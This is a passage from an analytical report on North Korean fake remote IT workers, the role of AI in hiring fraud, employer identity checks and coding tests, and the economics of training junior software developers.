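Employers can lose data as well as wages. The FBI says these developers almost always take company data out with them, because most have to record their screens so that their managers can track their work. Some also steal data deliberately. In the Wangs' case, a co-conspirator overseas copied files from a California defence contractor in early 2024, including technical data under military export controls. SecurityWeek's *Fake IT Workers Funneled Millions to North Korea, DOJ Says* covers an indictment of 14 North Koreans whom prosecutors accuse of stealing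 source code and threatening to release it unless the employer paid. The FBI says developers have more recently threatened people with violence to get paid.

### Where AI helps and where it doesn't

AI can now help with most stages that happen on a screen. Fortune reports that North Korean developers use it to build personas around real, verified identities. In their overview *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud*, Fisch, Junck and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Skadden, write that these workers also use AI to produce references, work samples and interview videos. The table compares these uses with the older methods.

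| Stage | Without AI | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Steal, buy, rent or borrow a real one | Altered photos and detailed online profiles |
| Work history | Shell companies, other people's accounts | Tailored résumés and invented work samples |
| Applications | Pay freelancers to apply by hand | Many more applications per person |
| Interview | Appear in person on camera, or pay a stand-in | Suggested answers during the call, accent tools, face-swapping |
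| Drug test or fingerprints | Pay a helper in the United States | Nothing |
| Company laptop | Pay a helper to host it | Nothing |
| The job itself | Do the work, or pay a cheaper freelancer | Code from AI tools, so that one person can hold several jobs |

AI has made this fraud cheaper to run, but the methods in the middle column were already enough to get people hired. The US government published its first joint advisory on North Korean IT workers in May 2022, and the Georgia case ended that November, the month ChatGPT came out.

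The steps where AI adds nothing limit how far the fraud can grow. A group can send ten times as many applications with a language model, but it still needs someone at an American address for each laptop. Consistent with this, the FBI reported in October 2026 that the fraudulent developers hired more people as employers and the police got better at catching them. They now pay Americans to appear on camera, attend meetings and verify identities. They look for people in financial trouble who will do this without asking questions. They also hire freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to apply for jobs, sit interviews or do the work for a fraction of the salary.

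Fake video gets the most attention, but few cases are well described. Lundin recounts one at Pindrop, a security company, where a man who called himself a Russian coder applied for a senior engineering job. The recruiter noticed that the applicant's expressions and lip movements didn't match his speech. He also paused unnaturally before answering an unexpected technical question. Eight days later, someone who looked like a different person applied through another recruiter with the same name and credentials. His picture improved after he dropped the call and rejoined.

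Pindrop caught this applicant, and companies can only describe the ones they catch, so this case is weak evidence of how often face-swapping succeeds. Impostors may not need face-swapping, since the one KnowBe4 hired got through four video interviews with his own face and one edited photo.

AI may matter more after people with false identities are hired than before. Fisch and colleagues say that these workers often use coding assistants to produce mediocre code, which lets one person hold several jobs without attracting complaints. As coding agents improve, the code may improve too, which would make poor work a less useful warning sign.

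### The American court cases

The largest case by number of employers is Christina Chapman's. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). She ran a laptop farm at her home in Arizona and helped North Korean developers use 68 stolen identities. The public radio station WYSU (2025) reports that the victims included a car maker, an aerospace manufacturer and a Silicon Valley technology company. The developers also tried and failed to get work at two government agencies.

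In April 2026, the Wangs received the longest and third-longest sentences in the table below. Their group used the identities of more than 80 Americans. Kejia Wang travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet people involved in the scheme and supervised at least five people in the United States, who together kept hundreds of company computers in their homes.

| Accomplices | Period | US employers | Money from employers | Prison sentence |
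|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | 2020–2023 | 309 | more than $17 million | 102 months |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | 2021–2024 | more than 100 | more than $5 million | 108 and 92 months |
| Erick Prince | 2020–2024 | more than 64 | more than $943,000 | 18 months |
| Matthew Knoot | 2022–2023 | at least 4 | more than $250,000 | 18 months |
| Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena Carrillo | 2019–2026 | about 70 | more than $3 million | charged in October 2026 |

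On average, each employer paid about $55,000 in Chapman's case, $50,000 in the Wangs' and $15,000 in Prince's. These sums are small compared with what American developers earn over several years, so many of the jobs were probably short or part-time.

Knoot's victims spent over $500,000 checking and repairing their systems, twice what they had paid the developers. The accomplices earned little for the risk they took. Chapman received $176,850 in fees, about 1% of the money that passed through her scheme, and Knoot received $15,100.

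On 31 July 2026 the United States and ten allies warned companies about North Korean IT workers (The Straits Times, *US, allies issue alert to companies over North Korea IT workers*, 2026). In August, Alger (2026) reported in *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* that one had got a job at a federal agency, which Chapman's clients had not managed to do. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) describes the same fraud outside technology.

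In the newest case, announced on 13 October, the Justice Department (2026) reported two arrests, charges against 14 people and searches at more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas, where agents seized about 187 devices. Prosecutors accuse Bostelle and Pena of hosting laptops and helping developers use fake identity documents, according to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026). The department didn't answer when Greig asked whether these charges were connected to the Texas searches, so the 70 employers and the 187 devices may belong to different schemes.

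North Texas e-News' *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network* (2026) quotes an FBI official in Dallas as saying that each seized laptop "potentially represents one company". The 187 devices include remote-control hardware as well as laptops, so the number of companies is probably below 187. The searches found fewer than five devices per home on average, while the Wangs' helpers had kept dozens each. This fits the FBI's observation that the groups now use more laptop farms with fewer laptops at each, so that one raid does less damage.

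### One offer for every 2,200 applications

Court cases begin with people who got hired, so they can't be used to measure how often applicants with false identities fail. The best evidence comes from Nisos, a security company that investigated a North Korean group after a suspected member applied for a job there in late 2024. Nisos reported that up to 22 people in the group sent at least 166,893 applications in roughly nine months, took part in more than 21,645 interviews and received at least 76 job offers.

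| | Whole group | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 166,893 | 7,586 |
| Interviews | 21,645 | 984 |
| Job offers | 76 | 3.5 |
| Applications per offer | about 2,200 | about 2,200 |
| Interviews per offer | about 285 | about 285 |

Each member of the group sent about 39 applications and sat about five interviews every working day. At 20 minutes per application, the applications alone would have taken each person more than 2,500 hours, but nine months of full-time work is only about 1,560 hours, so the group must have had a faster way to write them. Recruiting Headlines' *North Korean Cell Infiltrates U.S. Job Market with 167,000 Fake Applications* says the group used AI to tailor résumés and to suggest answers during interviews.

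Ashby's customers make about one hire per 291 applications, while the group needed over seven times as many applications to get one offer. The comparison is rough because Nisos counted offers and Ashby counts hires, and because the group applied for remote technology jobs, which may attract more competition.

Interviews were the least successful stage, with one in 285 leading to an offer. Employers often interview a candidate several times, though. If each application that reached this stage led to three interviews, about one in 95 of those applications ended in an offer. The figures don't show why the rest failed. Some interviewers may have spotted a fraud, and others may have preferred another candidate.

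Even so, the fraud is profitable. If an operative took all 3.5 jobs and each brought in $50,000 before it ended, as in the Wangs' case, the total would be $175,000. The operative would keep between $17,500 and $26,250 after the North Korean government took its share of 85% to 90%. The North Koreans in the SecurityWeek case had to earn at least $10,000 a month, or $120,000 a year.

Nisos's evidence comes from only one group, and the company sells protection against this kind of fraud. The group may also have been unusually careless, since Nisos was able to watch it.

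### How common are fake applicants?

The most quoted figure is a forecast by Gartner, a research and advisory company. According to Lundin, Gartner predicts that one in four applicants worldwide will be fake by 2028. News reports differ on whether the forecast refers to applicants or to candidate profiles.

The difference matters because one impostor can send thousands of applications. Suppose that 1,000 honest job seekers send 50 applications each, and two impostors send as many as each member of the Nisos group. If the honest applicants succeed at the rate in Ashby's data and the impostors at the rate in Nisos's, the results are:

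| | Honest applicants | Impostors | Impostors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Applications | 50,000 | 15,172 | 23% |
| Successful applications | about 172 | about 7 | 4% |

In this market, almost one application in four was fake, although only one job seeker in 500 was an impostor. Anyone citing a figure for "fake applicants" needs to specify which of these rows it comes from.

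Companies' own figures count only the cases they detected. Amazon's security chief said that the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean operatives from getting jobs, and that the number rose by 27% from quarter to quarter in 2025. These figures don't include the total number of applications, so they can't be used to calculate a rate, and some of the rise may come from better detection. According to Fortune, the security company CrowdStrike found that the number of companies where such workers had gained entry rose by 220% in a year. CrowdStrike had earlier counted more than 100 affected companies, according to Fisch and colleagues, so even after that increase the number would probably be a few hundred.

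The boldest claim, and the hardest to check, comes from Charles Carmakal of the security company Mandiant. He said in May 2025 that nearly every chief information officer he had spoken to admitted to hiring at least one North Korean IT worker. The people who talk to Mandiant about this are likely to be those with a problem. Mandiant, CrowdStrike, Nisos and Pindrop all sell security services, and law firms such as Skadden sell advice on the legal risks, so most of those who publicise the threat would benefit if employers worried about it more.

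Court findings are the most reliable evidence, but they cover only the cases that investigators found. Lundin counts 479 corporate victims in US prosecutions as of May 2026. This is the sum of three numbers in her article: 309 for Chapman, 40 for Didenko and 130 for a set of raids and indictments. At least one of Didenko's computers went to Chapman's laptop farm, so the total may count some companies twice. The total also predates the October indictment.

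Estimates of the money involved are far larger than the amounts proved in court. The United Nations estimates that North Korea earns $250 million to $600 million a year from remote workers, and Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, cites an estimate of $800 million. The cases in the table of accomplices and the Georgia case total about $27 million over seven years. Adding the $88 million that prosecutors allege in the SecurityWeek case brings the total to about $115 million, less than half of the lowest estimate for a single year. The gap doesn't prove the estimates wrong, because they cover the whole world and include undetected fraud.

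A rough check suggests that totals of $250 million to $800 million a year are at least possible. At $120,000 a year each, about 2,100 workers would earn $250 million and about 6,700 would earn $800 million. The FBI refers to thousands of such workers.

On these numbers, fake applicants can account for only a small part of the shortage of jobs for beginners. If 6,700 workers each held two American jobs, they would hold 13,400, compared with the roughly 500,000 programming jobs implied by the slowdown that Crane and Soto measured. Several known impostors also applied for senior jobs. Fake applicants do more harm to beginners by adding to the number of applications and making employers suspicious of remote candidates.

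None of the figures above comes from a random sample of applications. Verifying the identity of everyone in such a sample would be expensive and intrusive, and an applicant using a borrowed identity could still pass the checks.

### Impostors with no government behind them

According to the FBI, North Korea is the only country that uses state resources to place teams of workers in Western companies by fraud. Other people use some of the same methods for private gain. Didenko's customers, for example, were overseas IT workers, only some of them North Korean.

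| | Name the employer sees | Who does the work | Main risk to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-run scheme | Stolen, bought or lent | A North Korean developer, or a freelancer they pay | Sanctions, data theft, extortion |
| Private worker with a false identity | Stolen, bought or lent | That worker | An unknown person with access to its systems |
| Hired stand-in at the interview | The applicant's own | The applicant | A developer who can't do the job |
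| Secretly holding several jobs | The worker's own | The worker, part of the time | Less work than it pays for |

The worker in the last row isn't a fake applicant, because the employer knows who they are. They may be an able developer who has found that AI tools leave enough time for a second job. Surveys that ask employers about "candidate fraud" could easily count this worker with the other three.

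Employers can find it difficult to tell whether a suspicious worker is part of a North Korean operation. A person who works odd hours and is hard to reach could be a North Korean developer with four jobs or an American with two. Subcontracting makes this harder, because the person who joins the call may be a freelancer in Pakistan or Nigeria, while a North Korean developer collects most of the salary. The FBI accepts that North Korean involvement may be hidden from the victim. Some cases that look like ordinary fraud are therefore probably state-run, and vendors may be wrong to attribute some others to North Korea.

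An employer that pays a North Korean worker can break US sanctions without knowing it, since liability doesn't depend on intent. Fisch and colleagues found that neither the Justice Department nor the Treasury's sanctions office had brought a case against a company that hired such a worker by mistake. They warn that a company with weak controls could still face one, which gives employers a reason to check identities more strictly. However, the FBI cautions that aggressive checks can also screen out qualified, honest applicants.

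## How do employers check applicants, and what does checking cost honest beginners?

Employers can check applicants' identity and ability. Identity checks stop some impostors, but they also stop honest people, and when impostors are rare, most of the people stopped are honest. AI can now pass the remote coding tests that many employers relied on to check ability, and those tests had helped some unknown beginners get hired.

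### Matching a face to a document

In a remote identity check, the applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. Software then checks whether the document is genuine, the two faces match, and the camera is filming a live person instead of a photo, a mask or a screen. In its Remote Identity Validation Rally, the US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial software for each of these steps and set limits on how often the software could reject genuine people and accept frauds.

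| Step | Systems tested | Systems that met every minimum standard |
|---|---|---|
| Is the document genuine? | 7 | 1 |
| Do the faces match? | 16 | 10 |
| Is this a live person? | 18 | 2 |

Validating ID documents was the hardest step. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, one system rejected 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fraudulent ones.

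Face matching went much better. But Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system made 11 times as many errors when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner. This threat is realistic because a fraudster with hundreds of stolen identities can pick one whose owner resembles them demographically. In the tests for a live person, Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* found that only one of the 12 systems that require no action from the person stopped enough attacks.

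Honest people fail these checks too. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024), 3,991 people in the United States tried five commercial products on their own phones. The products wrongly rejected 10.5%, 14.3%, 14.6%, 15.8% and 53.1% of them. One product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than other participants. The data come from 2023 and 2024, and the products may have improved since. Small errors also add up when there are several checks: if three steps each independently stop 5% of genuine people, only 86% get through all three (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95).

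Even a perfect check would miss an applicant who uses a lent identity, because the lender can take the selfie.

### Seeing the applicant

For video interviews, the FBI advises employers to insist on an unobscured background and to ask applicants to point the camera out of a window and wave a hand in front of their face, which may disrupt an AI-generated image. The FBI gives no figures on how often these checks work.

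Interviewers can't rely on their eyes alone to spot a fake video. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), people watched silent five-second clips of a person speaking, some real and some made by seven recent video models. They spotted 52.6% of the generated clips and recognised 76.0% of the real ones, so they wrongly suspected about one real speaker in four. Nine automatic detectors did little better, with the best scoring 69.7 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

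An interviewer on a live call has more to go on, including sound, more time and the chance to ask something unexpected. An impostor is also more likely to swap a face than to generate a whole scene, and in two collections of more conventional fakes, people caught 74.5% and 69.8%. The study is therefore more a warning about future fake video than a measure of how often interviewers are fooled today.

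Meeting applicants in person defeats face-swapping. The FBI recommends in-person fingerprinting or drug tests where possible, and Fisch and colleagues recommend at least one in-person check before employment starts. But the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued with ten allied governments, warns that North Korean workers increasingly send other people to meet employers, though it too recommends in-person interviews. The FBI suggests keeping images from interviews to compare with the person who later does the job.

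### References, laptops and log-ins

The FBI tells employers to confirm past jobs and degrees directly with the companies and universities. Fisch and colleagues add that employers should find the contact details themselves, because a phone number from the applicant may belong to an accomplice. According to Lundin, KnowBe4 had checked its impostor's references only by email. Direct checks catch invented jobs unless a shell company confirms them, but they miss applicants who use a stolen identity with a real record.

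A remote impostor needs a helper to receive the work laptop, so some checks focus on the laptop. The FBI advises sending equipment only to the address on the identity document, and asking for more proof if the employee wants it sent elsewhere. KnowBe4 now sends laptops to pick-up points that require photo ID, and Lundin says this step alone would have prevented its bad hire. Someone who lends an impostor their identity could still collect the laptop with their own ID. Fisch and colleagues also suggest asking the new employee for the laptop's serial number, though a helper with the machine could read it out.

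The last check is monitoring workers after they are hired. Amazon caught one worker whose laptop was in Arizona but whose keystrokes took slightly too long to reach Seattle, a sign that someone was controlling the machine from abroad. ITPro's *FBI issues guidance for enterprises* reports that the FBI recommends looking for software that lets a person join several calls at once, and repeating identity checks throughout employment. Monitoring can catch people who have passed every earlier check, but only after they have access to the company's systems. To limit the damage, the FBI advises granting no access until the background check is complete.

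Welling, Shaheen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that dismissed impostors may reapply under new names, with résumés built on what they learned inside the company.

### Why most of the people flagged can be honest

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a company, and its check catches 90% of impostors and wrongly flags 3% of honest people. The results depend heavily on how many applicants are fake:

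| | 1% of applicants are fake | 10% of applicants are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake applicants | 100 | 1,000 |
| Fake applicants flagged | 90 | 900 |
| Fake applicants missed | 10 | 100 |
| Honest applicants | 9,900 | 9,000 |
| Honest applicants flagged | 297 | 270 |
| Honest share of everyone flagged | 77% | 23% |

The check is equally accurate in both columns. In the first, there are so many honest applicants that a 3% error rate flags more of them than there are impostors. The check flags equal numbers of honest applicants and impostors when about 3.2% of applicants are fake. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the true share, so an employer can't know which column it is in.

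The 3% is also optimistic. The best product in Fatima and colleagues' study wrongly rejected 10.5% of genuine people. If the company used that product and still caught 90% of impostors, it would flag about 1,040 honest applicants in the first column, or 92% of everyone flagged.

If the company rejects everyone flagged, it turns away 297 honest applicants to stop 90 impostors. If it instead gives those 387 people a second check with the same error rates and rejects only those flagged again, it rejects about 81 impostors and 9 honest people, but 19 impostors get through instead of 10.

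That calculation assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Someone whose phone takes blurry photos will probably fail a second selfie check, so the second check should be a different kind, such as a call with a recruiter. The company can also check only its finalists. With 50 finalists it would wrongly flag one or two honest people, but its recruiters would already have spent time on any impostors who got that far.

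### What the law allows

Sanctions law pushes US employers towards strict checks, but discrimination law limits how they can choose whom to check. Welling and colleagues, who advise employers at the law firm Holland & Knight, set out the main rules. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans hiring decisions based on race or national origin, so a recruiter can't single out applicants with a Korean surname or a foreign accent. The Immigration and Nationality Act bans discrimination by citizenship status, so employers can't advertise for US citizens only without a legal basis. It also bans unfair demands for documents when employers complete Form I-9, which confirms a person's right to work. Even an employer worried about fraud can't demand extra documents for the form, or recheck staff when the rules don't require it.

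They advise giving everyone in similar roles the same checks and recording objective reasons for any suspicion, such as a log-in from the wrong country. Some official warning signs don't fit this advice well, such as a profile that reads like poor machine translation, which is listed in the governments' July 2026 alert. An honest immigrant might write such a profile, and the alert acknowledges that an impostor can avoid this by using a language model.

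A check applied to every applicant can still affect some groups more than others, as with the product that rejected more Black participants. US law lets applicants challenge a neutral requirement that disproportionately excludes one racial group, unless the employer can show that it is job-related and necessary.

Other rules depend on the state or city. Lundin notes that employers must follow state biometric privacy laws. Illinois, for example, requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's face. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit and notice to candidates when employers use software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring. That law may not cover an identity check that only confirms a name, but it is more likely to cover a tool that ranks applicants by fraud risk.

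According to an article in the National Law Review, new vetting must also follow the rules on background checks. Under federal law, an employer that plans to reject someone because of a background report must first give them a copy, which gives honest applicants a chance to correct mistakes in it. Applicants don't get that chance when a recruiter drops them without explanation after an awkward video call.

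### How AI undermined the remote coding test

A remote coding test gives applicants programming problems to solve online or at home. These tests helped employers identify weak programmers, who couldn't produce a good solution in the time allowed. In *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist*, Newton reports that AI tools produced correct solutions in seconds when Canva, which makes design software, gave them its own interview questions. Newton adds that some candidates use tools designed to escape detection.

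*Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, Anthropic, January 2026) describes how a take-home test failed. About 1,000 candidates had completed it since early 2024. They had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip, and could use AI. By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude Code. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every human within the time limit.

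Hume wrote a second version of the test that began where Opus 4 had started to struggle, and cut the time limit to two hours. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour and matched the best human score by the end. It also solved a harder problem from Hume's own work before any candidate saw it. The current version consists of puzzles in a tiny, deliberately awkward programming language. Hume regrets that it no longer resembles the job. He tested it against Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

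For *Four Years of GenAI*, Mahmoud, Sharma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 people who hire software engineers in ten countries. Only 27%, a handful of people, were confident that they could tell a candidate's real skill when AI tools are available. The survey also found employers moving towards tasks they can watch candidates do, as Hume's experience would suggest.

### Interviews with AI, supervised rounds and work trials

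Some large employers now allow the tools and test how candidates use them:

| Employer | Date | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Canva | June 2025 | An AI-assisted round replaces the computer science fundamentals round for frontend and backend engineers |
| Meta | October 2025 | An AI-assisted round replaces one of two traditional coding rounds |
| Google | Second half of 2026 | In a pilot for some junior and mid-level US jobs, candidates find bugs in existing code and improve it with help from an AI assistant |

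The Meta date comes from Exponent, an interview-preparation company. Entrepreneur's *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews* reports that interviewers in Google's pilot will also grade "AI fluency", which includes writing prompts and debugging. The assistant is Google's Gemini model, according to Northeastern University's *Google’s AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026).

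Canva changed its questions as well as its rules. Instead of programming the Game of Life, a well-known simulation, a candidate might now have to build a control system for aircraft at a busy airport. The candidate can't settle what such a system should do with a single prompt, and so has to ask questions and make choices. Hörnlund (2025), in *AI Interview Success*, writes that Canva's interviewers look at how candidates approach an unclear problem, whether they understand the code they submit, and whether they stay in control of the AI. Candidates who let the AI do everything do badly.

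Other employers keep the old tasks but supervise them. Google has brought back mandatory in-person rounds, according to Lundin, which makes it harder to use AI secretly and impossible to use face-swapping. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, still sets take-home assignments but expects candidates to answer questions about them live. Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #146*, used accounts from 63 engineers and found that large technology companies were asking harder questions, while startups had dropped algorithm puzzles and take-home tests.

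A third way to check applicants is to watch them work as interns. In *A proposal*, a blog post about hiring juniors, Seldo (2026) reports that Shopify has increased its internships from about 100 a year to more than 1,000, and that Cloudflare set a goal of 1,111 interns for 2026. An internship lasts long enough to show how someone learns and works with others, which a two-hour test cannot show. Seldo objects that internships are slow and expensive, and that startups lack the money and experienced staff to supervise interns.

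### Do the new interviews predict performance?

Newton writes that Canva's new format gives "strong predictive signals" about candidates, but provides no data. Canva was still piloting the format at the time and could not yet have followed many of its hires for long.

Hume offers more evidence, though still only examples. The candidate with by far the best early score on the original test soon found a way round a software bug that was blocking a launch. For the latest version, Hume reports that scores match the quality of candidates' past work, but this doesn't show that they predict future work. Any such evidence is also limited because an employer sees the performance only of the people it hired, so it never learns how many it was wrong to reject.

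The older body of research on interviews is much larger. Seldo cites a 2022 review by Sackett and colleagues, which estimated the correlation between interview scores and job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews, where every candidate gets the same questions and is scored the same way, and 0.19 for unstructured ones. If an employer hires only from the better-scoring half of its candidates, and scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 64% of those hired after structured interviews would perform better than the typical candidate. That compares with about 56% after unstructured interviews and 50% if the employer picked at random.

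Romaniuk (2026) notes in *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* that this newer research corrected earlier estimates that were too high, but that it still ranks structured interviews among the better methods. The estimates cover many occupations but not AI-assisted coding rounds, so the evidence for asking every candidate the same questions is much stronger than the evidence for any particular rule about AI.

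Being watched during live coding can raise stress substantially and make people perform worse, according to experiments that Romaniuk reviews, so a supervised round partly measures composure. Romaniuk also surveyed 911 people, who remembered interviews becoming longer and more burdensome since 2005. That result deserves little weight, because they were recalling periods up to 20 years ago and every one of them gave identical answers to four separate questions about each period.

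### Who pays for the checks

The best evidence that these changes hurt beginners concerns the remote test. Hume found the original test especially valuable for candidates with little experience on paper, and because of it the Anthropic team hired several of its best performers straight from undergraduate study. The test took an afternoon and gave an unknown applicant the same chance as someone with a famous employer on their résumé. Employers that drop such tests without replacing them have to rely more on résumés, where beginners have the least to show.

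AI-assisted rounds could restore that chance. Google is starting them with junior and mid-level jobs, which suggests it thinks beginners can do well in these rounds. But to do well, candidates must judge what to build and whether code is sound, which usually takes experience. No published results show how beginners compare with experienced candidates. Mahmoud and colleagues found that hiring staff see larger gaps in graduates' skills than university teachers do, mostly in foundational skills unrelated to AI.

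Selfie checks don't seem to penalise youth. Fatima and colleagues report differences by race and skin tone, not age. Judgements about an applicant's history are more worrying. Fisch and colleagues' warning signs for impostors include a LinkedIn profile with few connections, a very simple portfolio website and a flustered interview from someone with extensive qualifications. Many honest 22-year-olds also have the first two. Sending laptops only to the address on an identity document could cause trouble for graduates who have just moved and whose licence still shows their parents' address. These risks are inferred from the guidance, and it is unknown how often employers turn down honest beginners for these reasons.

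Applicants who live far from an office have to spend time travelling to in-person rounds, and they pay the fare if the employer doesn't cover it. This is probably harder on beginners, who have less money saved and often need more interviews to get an offer, but nobody seems to have measured it.

Reliance on referrals may harm honest beginners more than any other check, and the harm may be the hardest to see. An employee who recommends a former colleague vouches that the person exists and can do the job, and risks some reputation if either is false. Referrals become more valuable to employers as they trust applications from strangers less, but people looking for a first job have few former colleagues to ask. Direct evidence that AI has increased the use of referrals in software hiring is lacking. The closest evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where employers gave more weight to workers' reputation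 scores after an AI writing tool appeared.

Seldo also cites The Pragmatic Engineer's finding that a growing share of employed new software graduates come from elite universities. This could be because employers are relying on familiar universities, but it could also happen if they were hiring fewer graduates and could be choosier.

A graduate's short record is at least quick to verify. A single call to a university can confirm a degree, and an employer that recruits on campus meets students in person at little cost to the students. Campus recruiting helps only students at the universities that employers visit.

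## Where will experienced developers come from?

A company that hires fewer beginners now is relying on others to train the experienced developers it will need later. The effects take years to appear. Whether a shortage follows depends on who pays for training, how well people learn when they use AI, and how much of experienced developers' work AI takes over in the meantime.

### Why a shortage would appear late

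Suppose an industry has 100 experienced developers. Each year 5% of them leave, and the five juniors hired five years earlier become experienced and replace them. Employers then cut junior hiring by 40%, from five a year to three.

The number of experienced developers stays the same for five years, because the juniors who become experienced in that time started before the cut. In year 6, five experienced developers leave and only three replace them, so the industry has 98. The last column shows what happens if employers notice this at once and go back to hiring five juniors a year.

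| End of year | Experienced developers if the cut is permanent | If hiring recovers in year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 98 | 98 |
| 10 | 91 | 91 |
| 15 | 84 | 93 |
| 20 | 79 | 95 |

Restoring hiring makes no difference until year 11, because the new juniors also need five years to become experienced. If employers never restore it, the number of experienced developers eventually settles at 60, where the three who leave each year (5%) are replaced by the three who join.

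In the US payroll records, employment of young workers in AI-exposed jobs began to fall in 2023, so the first smaller groups would reach five years' experience around 2028. The example leaves out some ways to fill the gap, such as hiring experienced people from abroad or persuading older developers to retire later. Its most doubtful assumption is that employers will keep needing 100 experienced developers.

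### Who pays for training

An employer that expected a shortage of experienced developers could train more people, but they might leave. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano starts from Gary Becker's argument that companies spend too little on training in general skills, which are equally useful to other employers. A rival can wait until another company has paid for the training and then offer a higher salary. Most programming skills are general in this sense.

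Companies trained beginners anyway because beginners did useful work while they learned. Garicano's example is a law firm that bills a first-year lawyer's contract reviews at $400 to $600 an hour. In software, juniors paid their way by fixing small bugs and writing routine code. Here are invented figures for one year of training a junior developer:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of routine coding | $60,000 | $5,000 |
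| Value of other work | $55,000 | $55,000 |
| Salary | −$80,000 | −$80,000 |
| Senior developer's time | −$30,000 | −$30,000 |
| Employer's gain or loss | +$5,000 | −$50,000 |

After AI, the routine coding is worth only $5,000 because an agent could do it for that much. Three years of training now cost the employer $150,000. Suppose the trained developer then produces work worth $160,000 a year. If the employer paid them $110,000, it would recover the cost of training in three years, but a rival that spent nothing on training could offer them $150,000.

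The training may still be worthwhile for the industry as a whole, since a junior developer could work for another 30 years. The developer could pay for the training by accepting a salary of $30,000, but few people could live on that, and banks don't usually lend against skills a person hasn't learned yet. However, some developers stay with an employer that pays less than its rivals, so companies recover part of the training cost.

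### Can apprenticeship survive AI?

In *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), Garicano and Rayo ask when training stays profitable for the employer. They extend the model from their 2017 paper, *Relational knowledge transfers*, in which an expert trains a novice who has no money and can't make a binding promise to pay later. The novice instead pays for the training by working for less than the value of what they produce. The expert teaches slowly because a novice who has learned everything has no reason to stay.

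A simplified version shows how this works. Let X be what a fully trained developer produces in a year, T the length of training in years, and r the rate at which both sides discount future income. The employer keeps everything the junior produces during training. The junior can leave at any time and earn what they currently produce, so the employer must teach slowly enough that finishing the training is worth more than leaving. This means that the junior's yearly output can be at most X × e^(−rT) at the start and must grow no faster than the rate r. The employer's total gain, discounted to the start, is:

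gain = T × X × e^(−rT)

Longer training gives the employer more years of work, but the junior must start at a lower level. The gain is largest when training lasts T = 1/r years, and the junior then starts at X/e, or about 37% of full output. If r is 20%, training lasts five years.

AI changes this by setting a minimum output at which training can start, because the work of a junior who produces less than AI can produce alone has no value to an employer. Let A be AI's output and X a fully trained person's output. If X is more than e (about 2.72) times A, training stays the same length, because the employer would have started the junior above A anyway. Otherwise training has to start at A and lasts only ln(X/A)/r years. AI can also raise X by making trained people more productive.

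| AI alone (A) | Trained developer (X) | X ÷ A | Years of training | Employer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $200,000 | – | 5.0 | $368,000 |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | 2.0 | 3.5 | $347,000 |
| $180,000 | $200,000 | 1.1 | 0.5 | $95,000 |
| $100,000 | $300,000 | 3.0 | 5.0 | $552,000 |
| $180,000 | $300,000 | 1.7 | 2.6 | $460,000 |

In the third row, the employer gains so little that the cost of recruiting a junior could exceed the gain. In the last row, the ratio is well below e, yet training is more profitable than it was without AI. Garicano and Rayo therefore treat a ratio above e as a guarantee that training is at least as profitable as before AI. Below e, employers may or may not keep training juniors, and further advances in AI could lead them to stop.

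Shorter training isn't necessarily bad for juniors. In the earlier model, training takes longer than it should because the expert holds knowledge back. With shorter training, a junior in the second row gets full pay a year and a half sooner. The danger is that the employer won't hire the junior at all.

Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes how a company could calculate its own ratio by comparing what a highly trained person produces using AI with what AI produces alone. Software companies would find this hard, because measuring output by the amount of code gives a very different answer from measuring it by the amount of finished software. The later abstract of *Training in the Age of AI* also defines the ratio differently, comparing the trained person with a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

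The simplified model also makes training look more profitable than it is in software. American developers earn a real salary from their first day, so employers keep much less of what juniors produce than in the model. The model also counts work that AI could have done alone as juniors' output.

### Who learns from whom

Training can get worse even if the number of junior jobs doesn't change. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Novices can't borrow, and wages can't fall below zero, so all they can offer a good mentor is their work.

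Each project has N units of routine work, of which machines can do I. An expert therefore hires N − I novices. The economy grows because the best experts pass their skills on to several people each, while the least skilled experts stop producing. In the long run, output in each generation is larger than in the one before by this factor:

growth factor = (N − I)^θ

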